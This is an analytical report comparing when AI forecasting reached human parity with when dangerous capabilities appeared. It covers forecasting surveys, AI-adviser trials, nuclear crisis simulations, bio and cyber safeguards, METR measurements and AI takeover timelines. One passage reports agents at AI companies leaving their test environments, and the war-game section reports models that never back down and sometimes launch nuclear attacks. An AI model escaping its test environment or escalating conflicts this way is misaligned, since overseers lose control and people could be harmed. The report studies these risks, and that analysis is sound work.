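Superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, sooner than the other two groups in LEAP expected. The institute called them "the most bullish group" in a blog post on 23 February 2026, and Good Judgment objected to the word "bullish".

Good Judgment complained that the post left out an important passage from the full report. In that passage, the institute explained that many respondents thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data but struggled with geopolitical judgment, and that some thought ForecastBench's design favoured AI. The post did say that people disagreed about what it would mean for AI to top the leaderboard, and superforecasters did give the earliest date for when it would. "Bullish" accurately described their view of the timing, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean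 more.

These predictions can't be scored yet, because the institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, and its July result showed only that AI had probably matched them. One superforecaster on the panel expected the last part of the improvement to be "brutally hard", and may still be right. But the superforecasters' advantage disappeared quickly. In its criticism of the blog post, Good Judgment stressed that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on market questions. About four months later, Cassi's system passed them on those questions.

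LEAP's longer-range results also need careful reading, because several important terms have no agreed definition. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI. LEAP asks panelists whether most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AI can outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The question will have a clear answer, but that answer depends on what the panel believes, which may lag behind what AI can do. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* and the accompanying report both needed revision after readers found an error in how the institute had framed a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress.

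### A lasting weakness or a few linked mistakes?

The table of missed forecasts makes the record look worse than it is, because most of the misses probably have the same cause. If AI improves faster than people expect, it will beat forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all at once. Statisticians estimate how much independent evidence a group of related forecasts contains with a simple formula:

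effective number of forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. On this view, forecasters misjudged the faster trend that began in 2024, and they repeated that one mistake in their forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and perhaps the Millennium Problem. Some experts Alexander consulted also doubt that AI poses a special problem for forecasters.

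But forecasters had already underestimated AI in 2022, before that trend began. By the spring of 2026 they knew about many of their mistakes, yet AI nearly reached the panel's forecasts for METR's measure less than three weeks after they were made. The 5% forecast came even later. A well-calibrated forecaster will see one in 20 such events happen, so this miss alone proves little, but it was in the same direction as most of the others. AI forecasters made the same mistake, which suggests that they share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress. They may have learned it from human writing or from market prices.

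The people who underestimated AI progress overestimated improvements in climate technology in the 2022 tournament, so they do not generally expect too little from technology. Their errors are probably specific to what AI can do. AI progress has surprised them perhaps two or three separate times, which is enough for a ministry to take the possibility of faster progress seriously, but not enough to show that forecasters will keep underestimating it.

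Forecasters seem to be adjusting. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than the experts had.

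They could also adjust too far. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed only 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario by the same group. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. A forecaster that learned from the past two years to extend every trend would do badly if progress slowed, as the more capable models did badly when measles outbreaks peaked.

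A ministry can allow for both mistakes by planning for a range of dates instead of the median. LEAP's median expert gave 2050 as the date when AI would outperform most professionals, but also gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, assuming it happens this century. If a safeguard takes many years to build and would be useless after the danger arrives, the earlier date matters more for deciding when to start.

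The ministry also needs forecasts of specific dangerous abilities, which may be less accurate than forecasts of other benchmark results. In Epoch AI's comparison, the largest error was on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, where the median forecast was 62% and AI reached 82%.

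## Trials of AI as a strategic adviser, and whether people use it

A ministry with a good forecast of when a dangerous AI capability will arrive still has to decide what to do about it. There is much less evidence that AI can give good strategic advice than that it can forecast. In trials, AI advisers have helped some people and harmed others, and there is hardly any public evidence that AI forecasts have changed decisions about AI.

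### Why advice is hard to score

Strategic advice is good if the people who receive it achieve their own aims better than they would have without it. Suppose an AI adviser recommends tighter controls on DNA synthesis, a ministry introduces them, and five years pass without an attack. The ministry cannot tell from this single result whether the controls prevented an attack or nobody was planning one.

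Researchers can get round this by giving an adviser to a random half of a large group and comparing the two halves. That works for small businesses but not for health ministries, because there are too few of them. Experts can also rate the advice immediately. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), human experts and language models both rated managers' business plans. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74, although the exact scores matched little more often than they would by chance. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings cannot show which ones would have worked.

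Researchers can also test a model on one part of an adviser's job, such as predicting which option will succeed, or put it in charge of an imaginary country. These methods all provide some evidence, but no benchmark yet shows whether a government would make better decisions with an AI adviser.

### The first trials

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes an early trial that measured real business outcomes, run in Kenya from May to November 2023. Researchers gave half of 640 small business owners, chosen at random, a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half received an online training guide. The adviser made almost no difference to average revenues and profits. They rose by 15% among owners whose businesses had been in the top half before the trial, but fell by nearly 10% among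 those in the bottom half.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the journal article on the trial, describes the gain more cautiously, stating only that the stronger owners "may have benefited". It states more definitely that the adviser affected the two groups differently.

The stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, some generic and some specific to their business. The weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices and buying advertising, which often reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their businesses. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

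The advice harmed the owners who most needed help, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI advice will rescue badly run institutions. A newer model might give less generic advice, especially if it could see a business's accounts. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a similar trial in Kampala with an adviser customised to help entrepreneurs understand their customers.

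Whether AI helps also depends on the task. In a 2023 experiment by the consulting firm BCG, people who used GPT-4 to come up with new products performed 40% better than people without it, but those who used it to solve a business problem performed 23% worse. Most of a ministry's strategic decisions are probably more like the business problem.

Experiments on whether AI helps people forecast have also had conflicting results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which using an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. The study did not establish why, but talking to any assistant may have made people think longer about the question.

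*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) found the opposite with nearly 300 managers and executives who forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Everyone was forecasting the same share, so their errors were closely linked, and the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate if the price had risen sharply. The experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT can make people more optimistic than that it makes them worse forecasters in general.

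### Managers with a purpose-built adviser

*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a larger trial, in which 976 managers wrote and then revised a plan for a profitable startup that would halve restaurant food waste in five years. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, the researchers' own set of three AI assistants, which guide people through a particular method of strategic reasoning. Both AI tools appeared to users as "Aristotle".

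The table shows how much more the managers' scores rose with each tool than without AI. Experts rated the plans from 1 to 5, and the managers estimated their own chances of success as a percentage. "No clear effect" means a p-value above 0.1.

| Managers | Plan quality with GPT-4o | Plan quality with Aristotle | Own estimate of success with GPT-4o | Own estimate of success with Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
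| All 976 | +0.26 | no clear effect | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 184 with at least ten years' experience | no clear effect | +0.42 | no clear effect | +4.0 points |
| 113 with PhDs | +0.55 | no clear effect | +4.7 points | +8.4 points |

GPT-4o slightly improved the average plan. Aristotle didn't improve it, but raised managers' opinions of their own plans about twice as much as GPT-4o did. This is worrying for a ministry, because officials who feel sure of a poor plan have less reason to look for a better one.

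On a seven-point scale, experienced managers' confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 points more with Aristotle than without it, a larger increase than the average for all Aristotle users. This does not fit well with the researchers' emphasis that Aristotle helped experienced managers "without confidence inflation". The extra confidence may have been justified, since the plans also improved. But luck could explain that improvement, because its p-value was 0.046 and the trial compared many outcomes across several groups.

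The managers also used the tools very little. Those who sent messages averaged about two, and 39% asked a single question. Among people with PhDs, 64% of those who used Aristotle asked just one question, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o. A ministry might question its adviser for weeks, so the trial is weak evidence about what a good adviser could do for a patient user, though it is better evidence about what happens when busy people try a new tool once.

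### Learning which advice to trust

The Kenyan results suggest that users need to recognise bad advice, which may be especially hard in strategy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes three experiments in which people talked with AI assistants of varying reliability. People learned how far to rely on the assistant only when they found out the right answers afterwards. A ministry seldom finds out the right answer to a strategic question, so it could follow a poor adviser for years without noticing.

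It could give its officials some feedback by having the adviser also forecast events in the next few months and scoring those forecasts. This would expose an adviser that was generally unreliable, but if the adviser scored well, officials might trust it too much on other questions. In a study of emergency planning, *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), policymakers who had checked a simulation on ordinary situations then also trusted it in unfamiliar ones. Such trust makes a new tool easier to introduce, but success in ordinary situations is only limited evidence of how well the tool will work in unfamiliar ones.

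Training may reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less of this bias among people at the United States Military Academy than among the general public. The paper attributes the difference to training in decision-making and in AI, which is plausible, though people at a military academy differ from the public in many other ways.

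### Picking ventures and predicting policies

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well AI can choose between investments. Language models compared pairs drawn from 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. The models saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers made the same kind of comparisons, and three investors with MBAs ranked all the projects.

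The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best investor. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. The investors' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.19.

The managers did much better at finding the few projects that raised the most. Funds raised ranged from $10 to about $482,000, so an investor could do well by picking a handful of winners, whatever the order of the rest. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, which was similar to the best language models' results and far above the best investor's 50%. The paper's discussion gives 50% as the best human result, which is true only of individuals. The managers' result makes the models' victory less complete, but it does not show that the managers were as good as the models,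 because one or two very successful projects could have decided this measure.

Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn that adding human judgment can make good machine judgment worse. But they combined the rankings by simple rules, and Tiwari and colleagues found that a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one when past results determine how much weight the weaker one gets. The same could be true of a human adviser working with a better machine.

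The study also offers slight evidence on whether strategic skill can advance separately from other skills. Among 19 models, those with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to rank the ventures better. Programming scores had no clear relationship with how well the models ranked them. This is consistent with coding skill advancing ahead of strategic skill, but 19 models are too few to establish it.

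Kickstarter is an easier setting than government. The models all worked from standard summaries, the results came quickly, and no rival changed course in response to the choice. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that the result did not depend on how well the person choosing could carry out a plan.

Predicting the results of randomised trials comes closer to giving advice, because a trial measures what an action causes. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had AI forecast the effects of a wide range of economic programmes from researchers' pre-registered plans. Its forecasts of the average effect were good. Its uncertainty ranges were fairly well calibrated, and wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

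A ministry could use such forecasts to compare two ways of getting laboratories to report accidents. Vivalt notes that decision-makers often have no trial to consult, so AI forecasts only need to be better than human ones to be useful. But the results are weaker evidence about policies with no precedent, such as an arms control treaty, which economists cannot test in trials the way they have often tested cash grants.

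### Crisis war games

Simulations can test advice about events that are rare or have never happened. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action had changed knew that it was unintended.

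In 329 turns, no model made a concession or withdrew, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

The results also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate against the other models fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%. Each percentage comes from at most eight games, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously. Before relying on an AI adviser in a crisis, a ministry should describe the same crisis to it in several ways and see whether the advice changes.

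Other simulations have found similar aggression. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier one in which models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days and chose among 27 actions. None of the models reduced the conflict over the course of a simulation, and all tended to build up arms. Payne also cites a comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same crisis between the United States and China.

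None of these games can show whether a model would give a government good advice. A player who never backs down may win most nuclear crises, but a single loss could be catastrophic. The models were also playing leaders instead of advising them, and a model that plays a ruthless leader might still advise a real leader to be careful.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation in which eight models bargain over Greenland, lists further problems. No humans played the same game for comparison, and different names for the actions or different assumed payoffs might have changed the results. The paper also cautions that the patterns it found are not real political psychology.

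Adding human players would solve only part of this problem. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of MBA participants the same briefings and choices in four geopolitical simulations. Such a comparison can show whether models choose as people do, but not whether either group chose well.

The Greenland paper also warns against using one company's models throughout a government, because every department would then get advice with the same political assumptions. Using a mix of models may help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that discussion between different models made forecasts more accurate, but discussion between copies of the same model did not.

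### What $8 buys, and who is buying

Specialised forecasting systems now produce something closer to a short research report than a bare probability. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that Alexander got from FutureSearch in five minutes for $8, which gave respiratory infections in the United States only a 7% chance of halving by 2040. The reasons given were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of vaccine research had failed, and that the project he was asking about did not expect to have products for at least five to seven years. Other reasons were that people might not keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and that the United States has no routine count of colds that could show whether the project had worked. The system's response also included easier goals to forecast, such as a 25% reduction by 2035.

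A ministry might find these reasons more useful than the 7%. It could check them and then look for an obstacle it could remove, for example by starting to count colds.

So far, the clearest use of these systems is making money. One founder reported huge profits on Kalshi, and another told Alexander that his system was beating the stock market by 25%, with returns that didn't depend on the market rising. Alexander believes both, though he accepts that the stock market result could be luck. Even real profits would not prove that AI has better judgment than the best humans, because a bot can search hundreds of markets every week for badly priced bets, many too small to be worth a person's time. The Kalshi founder did not expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already made most of the easy profits.

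There is far less evidence of AI forecasts influencing decisions about AI. Alexander mentions that Google DeepMind used superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models, but those forecasters were human. AI companies and governments may well consult AI systems privately, but outsiders would have trouble seeing this.

Some institutions may not know where AI would help them. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, especially in product development and strategy. A ministry might likewise benefit more from learning how another ministry used forecasts successfully than from a slightly more accurate system.

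### Why accurate forecasts may change little

Many people who advise governments and companies doubt that decision-makers will use forecasts much more if accuracy improves, because they think forecasts arrive too late in the decision. An official who orders extra hospital beds has already predicted that patients will need them, usually without writing it down. By the time anyone asks for a formal forecast, officials have decided which outcomes matter, which options are realistic and what they can ignore. They seldom reconsider any of this when they are given a probability.

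Public forecasts also tend not to address the questions decision-makers need answered. A forecasting site may ask whether a new virus will spread to 50 countries, when a health ministry needs to know whether its own hospitals will run short of nurses. Even a forecast about those hospitals would not show the ministry how to prevent a shortage. An explanation of how the virus spreads might help more, because it would suggest what to do.

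The emergency planning study provides some evidence for this view. The policymakers cared less about whether the simulation predicted people's exact movements than about whether it could justify changes to training, staffing, public messages or infrastructure. When the simulation looked wrong to them, they explained why, which revealed practical knowledge they had not previously put into words. The study involved only one institution, but it suggests that officials may want a tool they can challenge and correct.

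Harford reports that Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Just reading forecasts probably doesn't have this benefit.

### The case for cheap, public forecasts

Supporters of AI forecasting reply that many of these problems arise because human forecasters are expensive and because of how they compete. Forecasters who earn money or prestige only for accuracy have little incentive to write clear explanations, which take time and may help rivals. An AI system will explain its sources and assumptions if its developer asks it to, including where it looked for contrary evidence and found none. Because it is cheaper, it can also help earlier, for example by turning a vague worry about pathogens into 30 specific questions, forecasting them all, and comparing options the minister had not considered.

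Publishing the forecasts could get them used despite officials' reluctance to ask for them. A minister committed to a plan has little reason to commission a forecast that might embarrass her, but journalists and opposition politicians could cite a public one. Chatbots could also include it in their answers to people who had never heard of AI forecasting.

Alexander adds that people may accept a forecast like "11%" more readily from a machine than from a human, because they expect machines to talk that way. A well-known AI forecaster would also be easier to cite than a little-known team of superforecasters. But he is pessimistic about quick results. He says governments already keep policies that no honest expert supports, and he sees intelligent people post false claims that they could have quickly checked with a chatbot. He thinks trust is more likely to grow over many years, if AI makes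 some impressive predictions.

The reply is convincing about cost and explanation, but less so about whether people will accept answers they dislike. Public forecasts might change a minister's decisions by giving her critics better arguments, but this would be slow and would use up some of the ministry's lead time.

### A treaty at 1%

Alexander's question about a treaty shows how hard it can be to accept an unwelcome forecast. FutureSearch and Preseen gave 1% and 2.2% chances, respectively, that the United States and China would reach a verified agreement to slow AI down. Alexander set these forecasts aside, even though he was enthusiastic about the systems and, unlike a minister, had no political career to protect.

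He had some good reasons. The systems have hardly any track record of forecasting unprecedented changes to society, and, as he points out, AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. But those better predictions were mostly about AI itself, and a treaty also depends on what two rival governments will accept. Rapid progress might frighten them into an agreement, so underestimating AI could have made the forecasts somewhat too low, which is a reason to adjust them upwards rather than ignore them.

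Suppose Alexander had thought the treaty had a 20% chance. If he took the systems' answer as roughly 1.6% and gave it only a quarter of the weight, his estimate would fall to about 15%. He should not count the two answers as fully independent opinions, because the systems may share models, sources and mistakes.

Still, a 1% chance would not by itself show that his movement was wasting its money. It would also need to know how much its work could raise that chance:

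net benefit = increase in the chance of a treaty × value of the treaty − cost

If spending $50 million raised the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2%, it would be worthwhile as long as the treaty was worth more than $5 billion to the donors. If it raised the chance only to 1.01%, the treaty would have to be worth more than $500 billion. The systems' answers are consistent with both cases. The movement would need a causal forecast to tell which is right, and AI has a much weaker record on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones.

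The movement could therefore have got more from the systems by asking what was preventing an agreement. If the main obstacle was that neither government would let foreigners inspect its data centres, the movement could fund checks that reveal nothing about the work done there. It could then ask how much such checks would raise the chance of an agreement, and treat the answer with more caution than an ordinary forecast.

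Publishing only the 1% forecast could also do harm, because donors and diplomats might give up on the treaty and make the forecast more likely to come true. Harford warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that would make them. Publishing the obstacles alongside the forecast would at least let the treaty's supporters check the reasoning and see what they would have to change.

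## When dangerous capabilities appeared, set beside the forecasting record

By mid-2025, two leading AI companies could no longer rule out that their models might help an amateur make a biological weapon. AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters about a year later. Hacking ability jumped in April 2026, just as a team of bots was reaching the level of the Metaculus Pros, and AI seems to have begun speeding up AI research substantially around the same time or a little later. Some of the worst dangers, such as AI taking over against people's wishes, haven't arrived. Whether forecasting matured first therefore depends on which danger one means, and on whether a capability counts as having appeared once a company takes precautions against it.

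### Biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards are meant to make the model harder to steal or to misuse for catastrophic harm. They include separate programs that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

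Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards if a model reaches a set level of ability, or if the company has not yet established that the model falls well short of it. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 without having determined whether Opus 4 needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that it did not. Their introduction was therefore a precaution and does not show that Opus 4 had reached that level.

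When Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it concluded that the model did not need the safeguards but that one of its next models might. This forecast did not have to be precise, because the blocking programs added only moderate computing costs, so Anthropic could introduce them early. Tightening controls on DNA synthesis is more costly, so a ministry considering it needs a more accurate forecast of when dangerous capabilities will appear.

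On 17 July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, which OpenAI defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. In August 2026, OpenAI treated two new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and hacking.

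Two companies made the same decision within about two months, which suggests that models were getting close to the threshold. But neither company had shown that its model let novices do anything they couldn't do without it.

### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is stronger, because testers can watch a model break into a computer. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that models had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was notably better in February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected companies so they could secure their own software.

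The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Sceptics who had said it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

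Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding new flaws. In April, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But the organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched much harder, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. In curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. April 2026 is therefore a good date for a demonstrated jump in AI's ability to exploit flaws, but AI was probably already good at finding them.

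### Long autonomous tasks

METR tracks autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the 80% measure used in the LEAP survey and a 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person, and the horizon does not measure how long the model could act without supervision.

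GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

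These figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the method. But a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date AI reached any given horizon by about five months.

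*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published in November and included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

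Models may manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimated length was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold difference is about 20 months of progress, so models could reach a threshold based on real research work that much later than one based on METR's tasks.

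Agents at several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also left their test environments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the most serious of these incidents as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI down.

### AI research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another reason in September: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR had a chance to check this from inside his company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees.

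The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without it Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. The estimated overall pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

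Outsiders can check only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. A doubled pace doesn't mean that AI does half the work, and people could still be choosing nearly all of the research directions.

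METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The dates side by side

The table gives the lead time for each pair of milestones in whole calendar months. A positive number means forecasting came first. The forecasting milestones are the bot team's near-tie with the Pros in the spring contest, which ended in April 2026; parity with the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench in July; and the summer near-tie, which the table counts as August.

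| Dangerous capability | Kind of evidence | Date | Lead from spring near-tie | Lead from ForecastBench parity | Lead from summer near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons (Claude Opus 4) | Precaution | May 2025 | −11 | −14 | −15 |
| Help with biological weapons (ChatGPT agent) | Precaution | July 2025 | −9 | −12 | −13 |
| Software tasks of about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | Measured, very uncertain | February 2026 | −2 | −5 | −6 |
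| Exploiting software flaws (Claude Mythos Preview) | Demonstrated | April 2026 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research | Plausibly crossed | July 2026 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| AI research at about twice its former pace | Estimated | October 2026 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| AI building its successors alone, or taking over | Not reached | After early December 2026 | More than 7 | More than 4 | More than 3 |

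Forecasting came after dangerous capabilities in biology and autonomy, and at best at the same time in hacking. It came first in AI research only if the capability is dated from METR's assessment in October rather than from the start of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the faster progress goes back to October 2025, although other causes probably mattered more than AI at first. Counting from then would put the AI research capability nine months before ForecastBench parity.

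The other abilities also existed before the dates given in the table. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview before it announced the model, and the bots that nearly matched the Pros had been forecasting since January. Differences of a month or two between dates therefore mean very little.

One unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, put hacking ahead of forecasting. On Epoch AI's trend, AI would have reached that model's level at exploiting flaws in about November 2026, four months after parity on ForecastBench. Instead, AI reached it three months before parity. Epoch AI's interval for the trend date runs from July 2026 to May 2027, so forecasting would probably have come first if progress had been steady.

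The choice of forecasting threshold can change the order just as much. The Pros' lead over the bots was not statistically significant in the last quarter of 2024, but it was significant again in both of the next two quarters. Counting that one quarter as parity would mean forecasting matured about five months before Claude Opus 4, though this standard is too weak to establish maturity.

A health ministry might reasonably set a much higher standard. It might require conditional forecasts as good as those of top superforecasters, which AI had probably still not matched by November 2026. Or it might require evidence that governments make better decisions with an AI adviser, and no such evidence exists. By either standard, every danger in the table that has arrived came before mature forecasting. The gap is already eight months for Mythos Preview and 19 months for Opus 4.

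Raising the threshold for danger has the opposite effect. If AI counts as dangerous in biology only once a trial shows that it helps a novice produce a weapon, the companies' precautions in 2025 do not establish when AI became dangerous, and forecasting could still have matured first. But the ministry could not reasonably wait for such a trial before acting.

No pair in the table gives the ministry enough time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that it needs 14 months to adopt a forecasting system and put a safeguard into effect. Even if it had started at the spring near-tie, six months before METR's October assessment, it would have finished eight months late.

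### Thresholds that AI has not reached

Forecasting has already come before an uncontrolled AI takeover, since no takeover has happened. How much use this lead will be depends on how long it lasts, and several people revised their estimates after METR's assessment of Anthropic:

- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports.
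- Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows AI down.
- The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all office work is July 2027. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption in its model and got February 2029.

The next table compares these dates with parity on ForecastBench and with the schedule of a ministry that starts in December 2026. The ministry has 14 months of work to do, so it would finish in February 2028.

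| Estimate | Date | Lead from ForecastBench parity, in months | Months to spare for the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible takeover (Christiano) | May to November 2027 | 10 to 16 | −9 to −3 |
| Top-expert AI (AI Futures Project) | July 2027 | 12 | −7 |
| Superintelligence (Jurkovic) | Early 2028 | 18 to 20 | About 0 |
| Top-expert AI (ronbodkin) | February 2029 | 31 | 12 |

These are estimates of different things. A superintelligent system might be able to take over without doing so, and Christiano was describing a possibility. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, but the people in this table expect unusually fast progress, so their dates could be too early.

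The long lead in the last row may be less helpful than it looks. ronbodkin gets the later date by assuming that AI's judgment will improve much more slowly on questions with no easily measured answer, such as whether a research result has real value, than on questions it can test. METR's results on open-ended tasks give some support to this. But strategic advice depends on much the same kind of judgment, so slow improvement would delay good advice as well as dangerous capabilities. The ministry would have more time to use AI forecasts, but perhaps no more time with an adviser it could rely on.

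### Slowing the dangerous side

Delaying a danger by four months adds as much lead time as getting good forecasts four months earlier. The delay may be more useful because it also gives institutions longer to act on the forecasts, while scaffolds and training for forecasting only bring the forecasts forward by some months.

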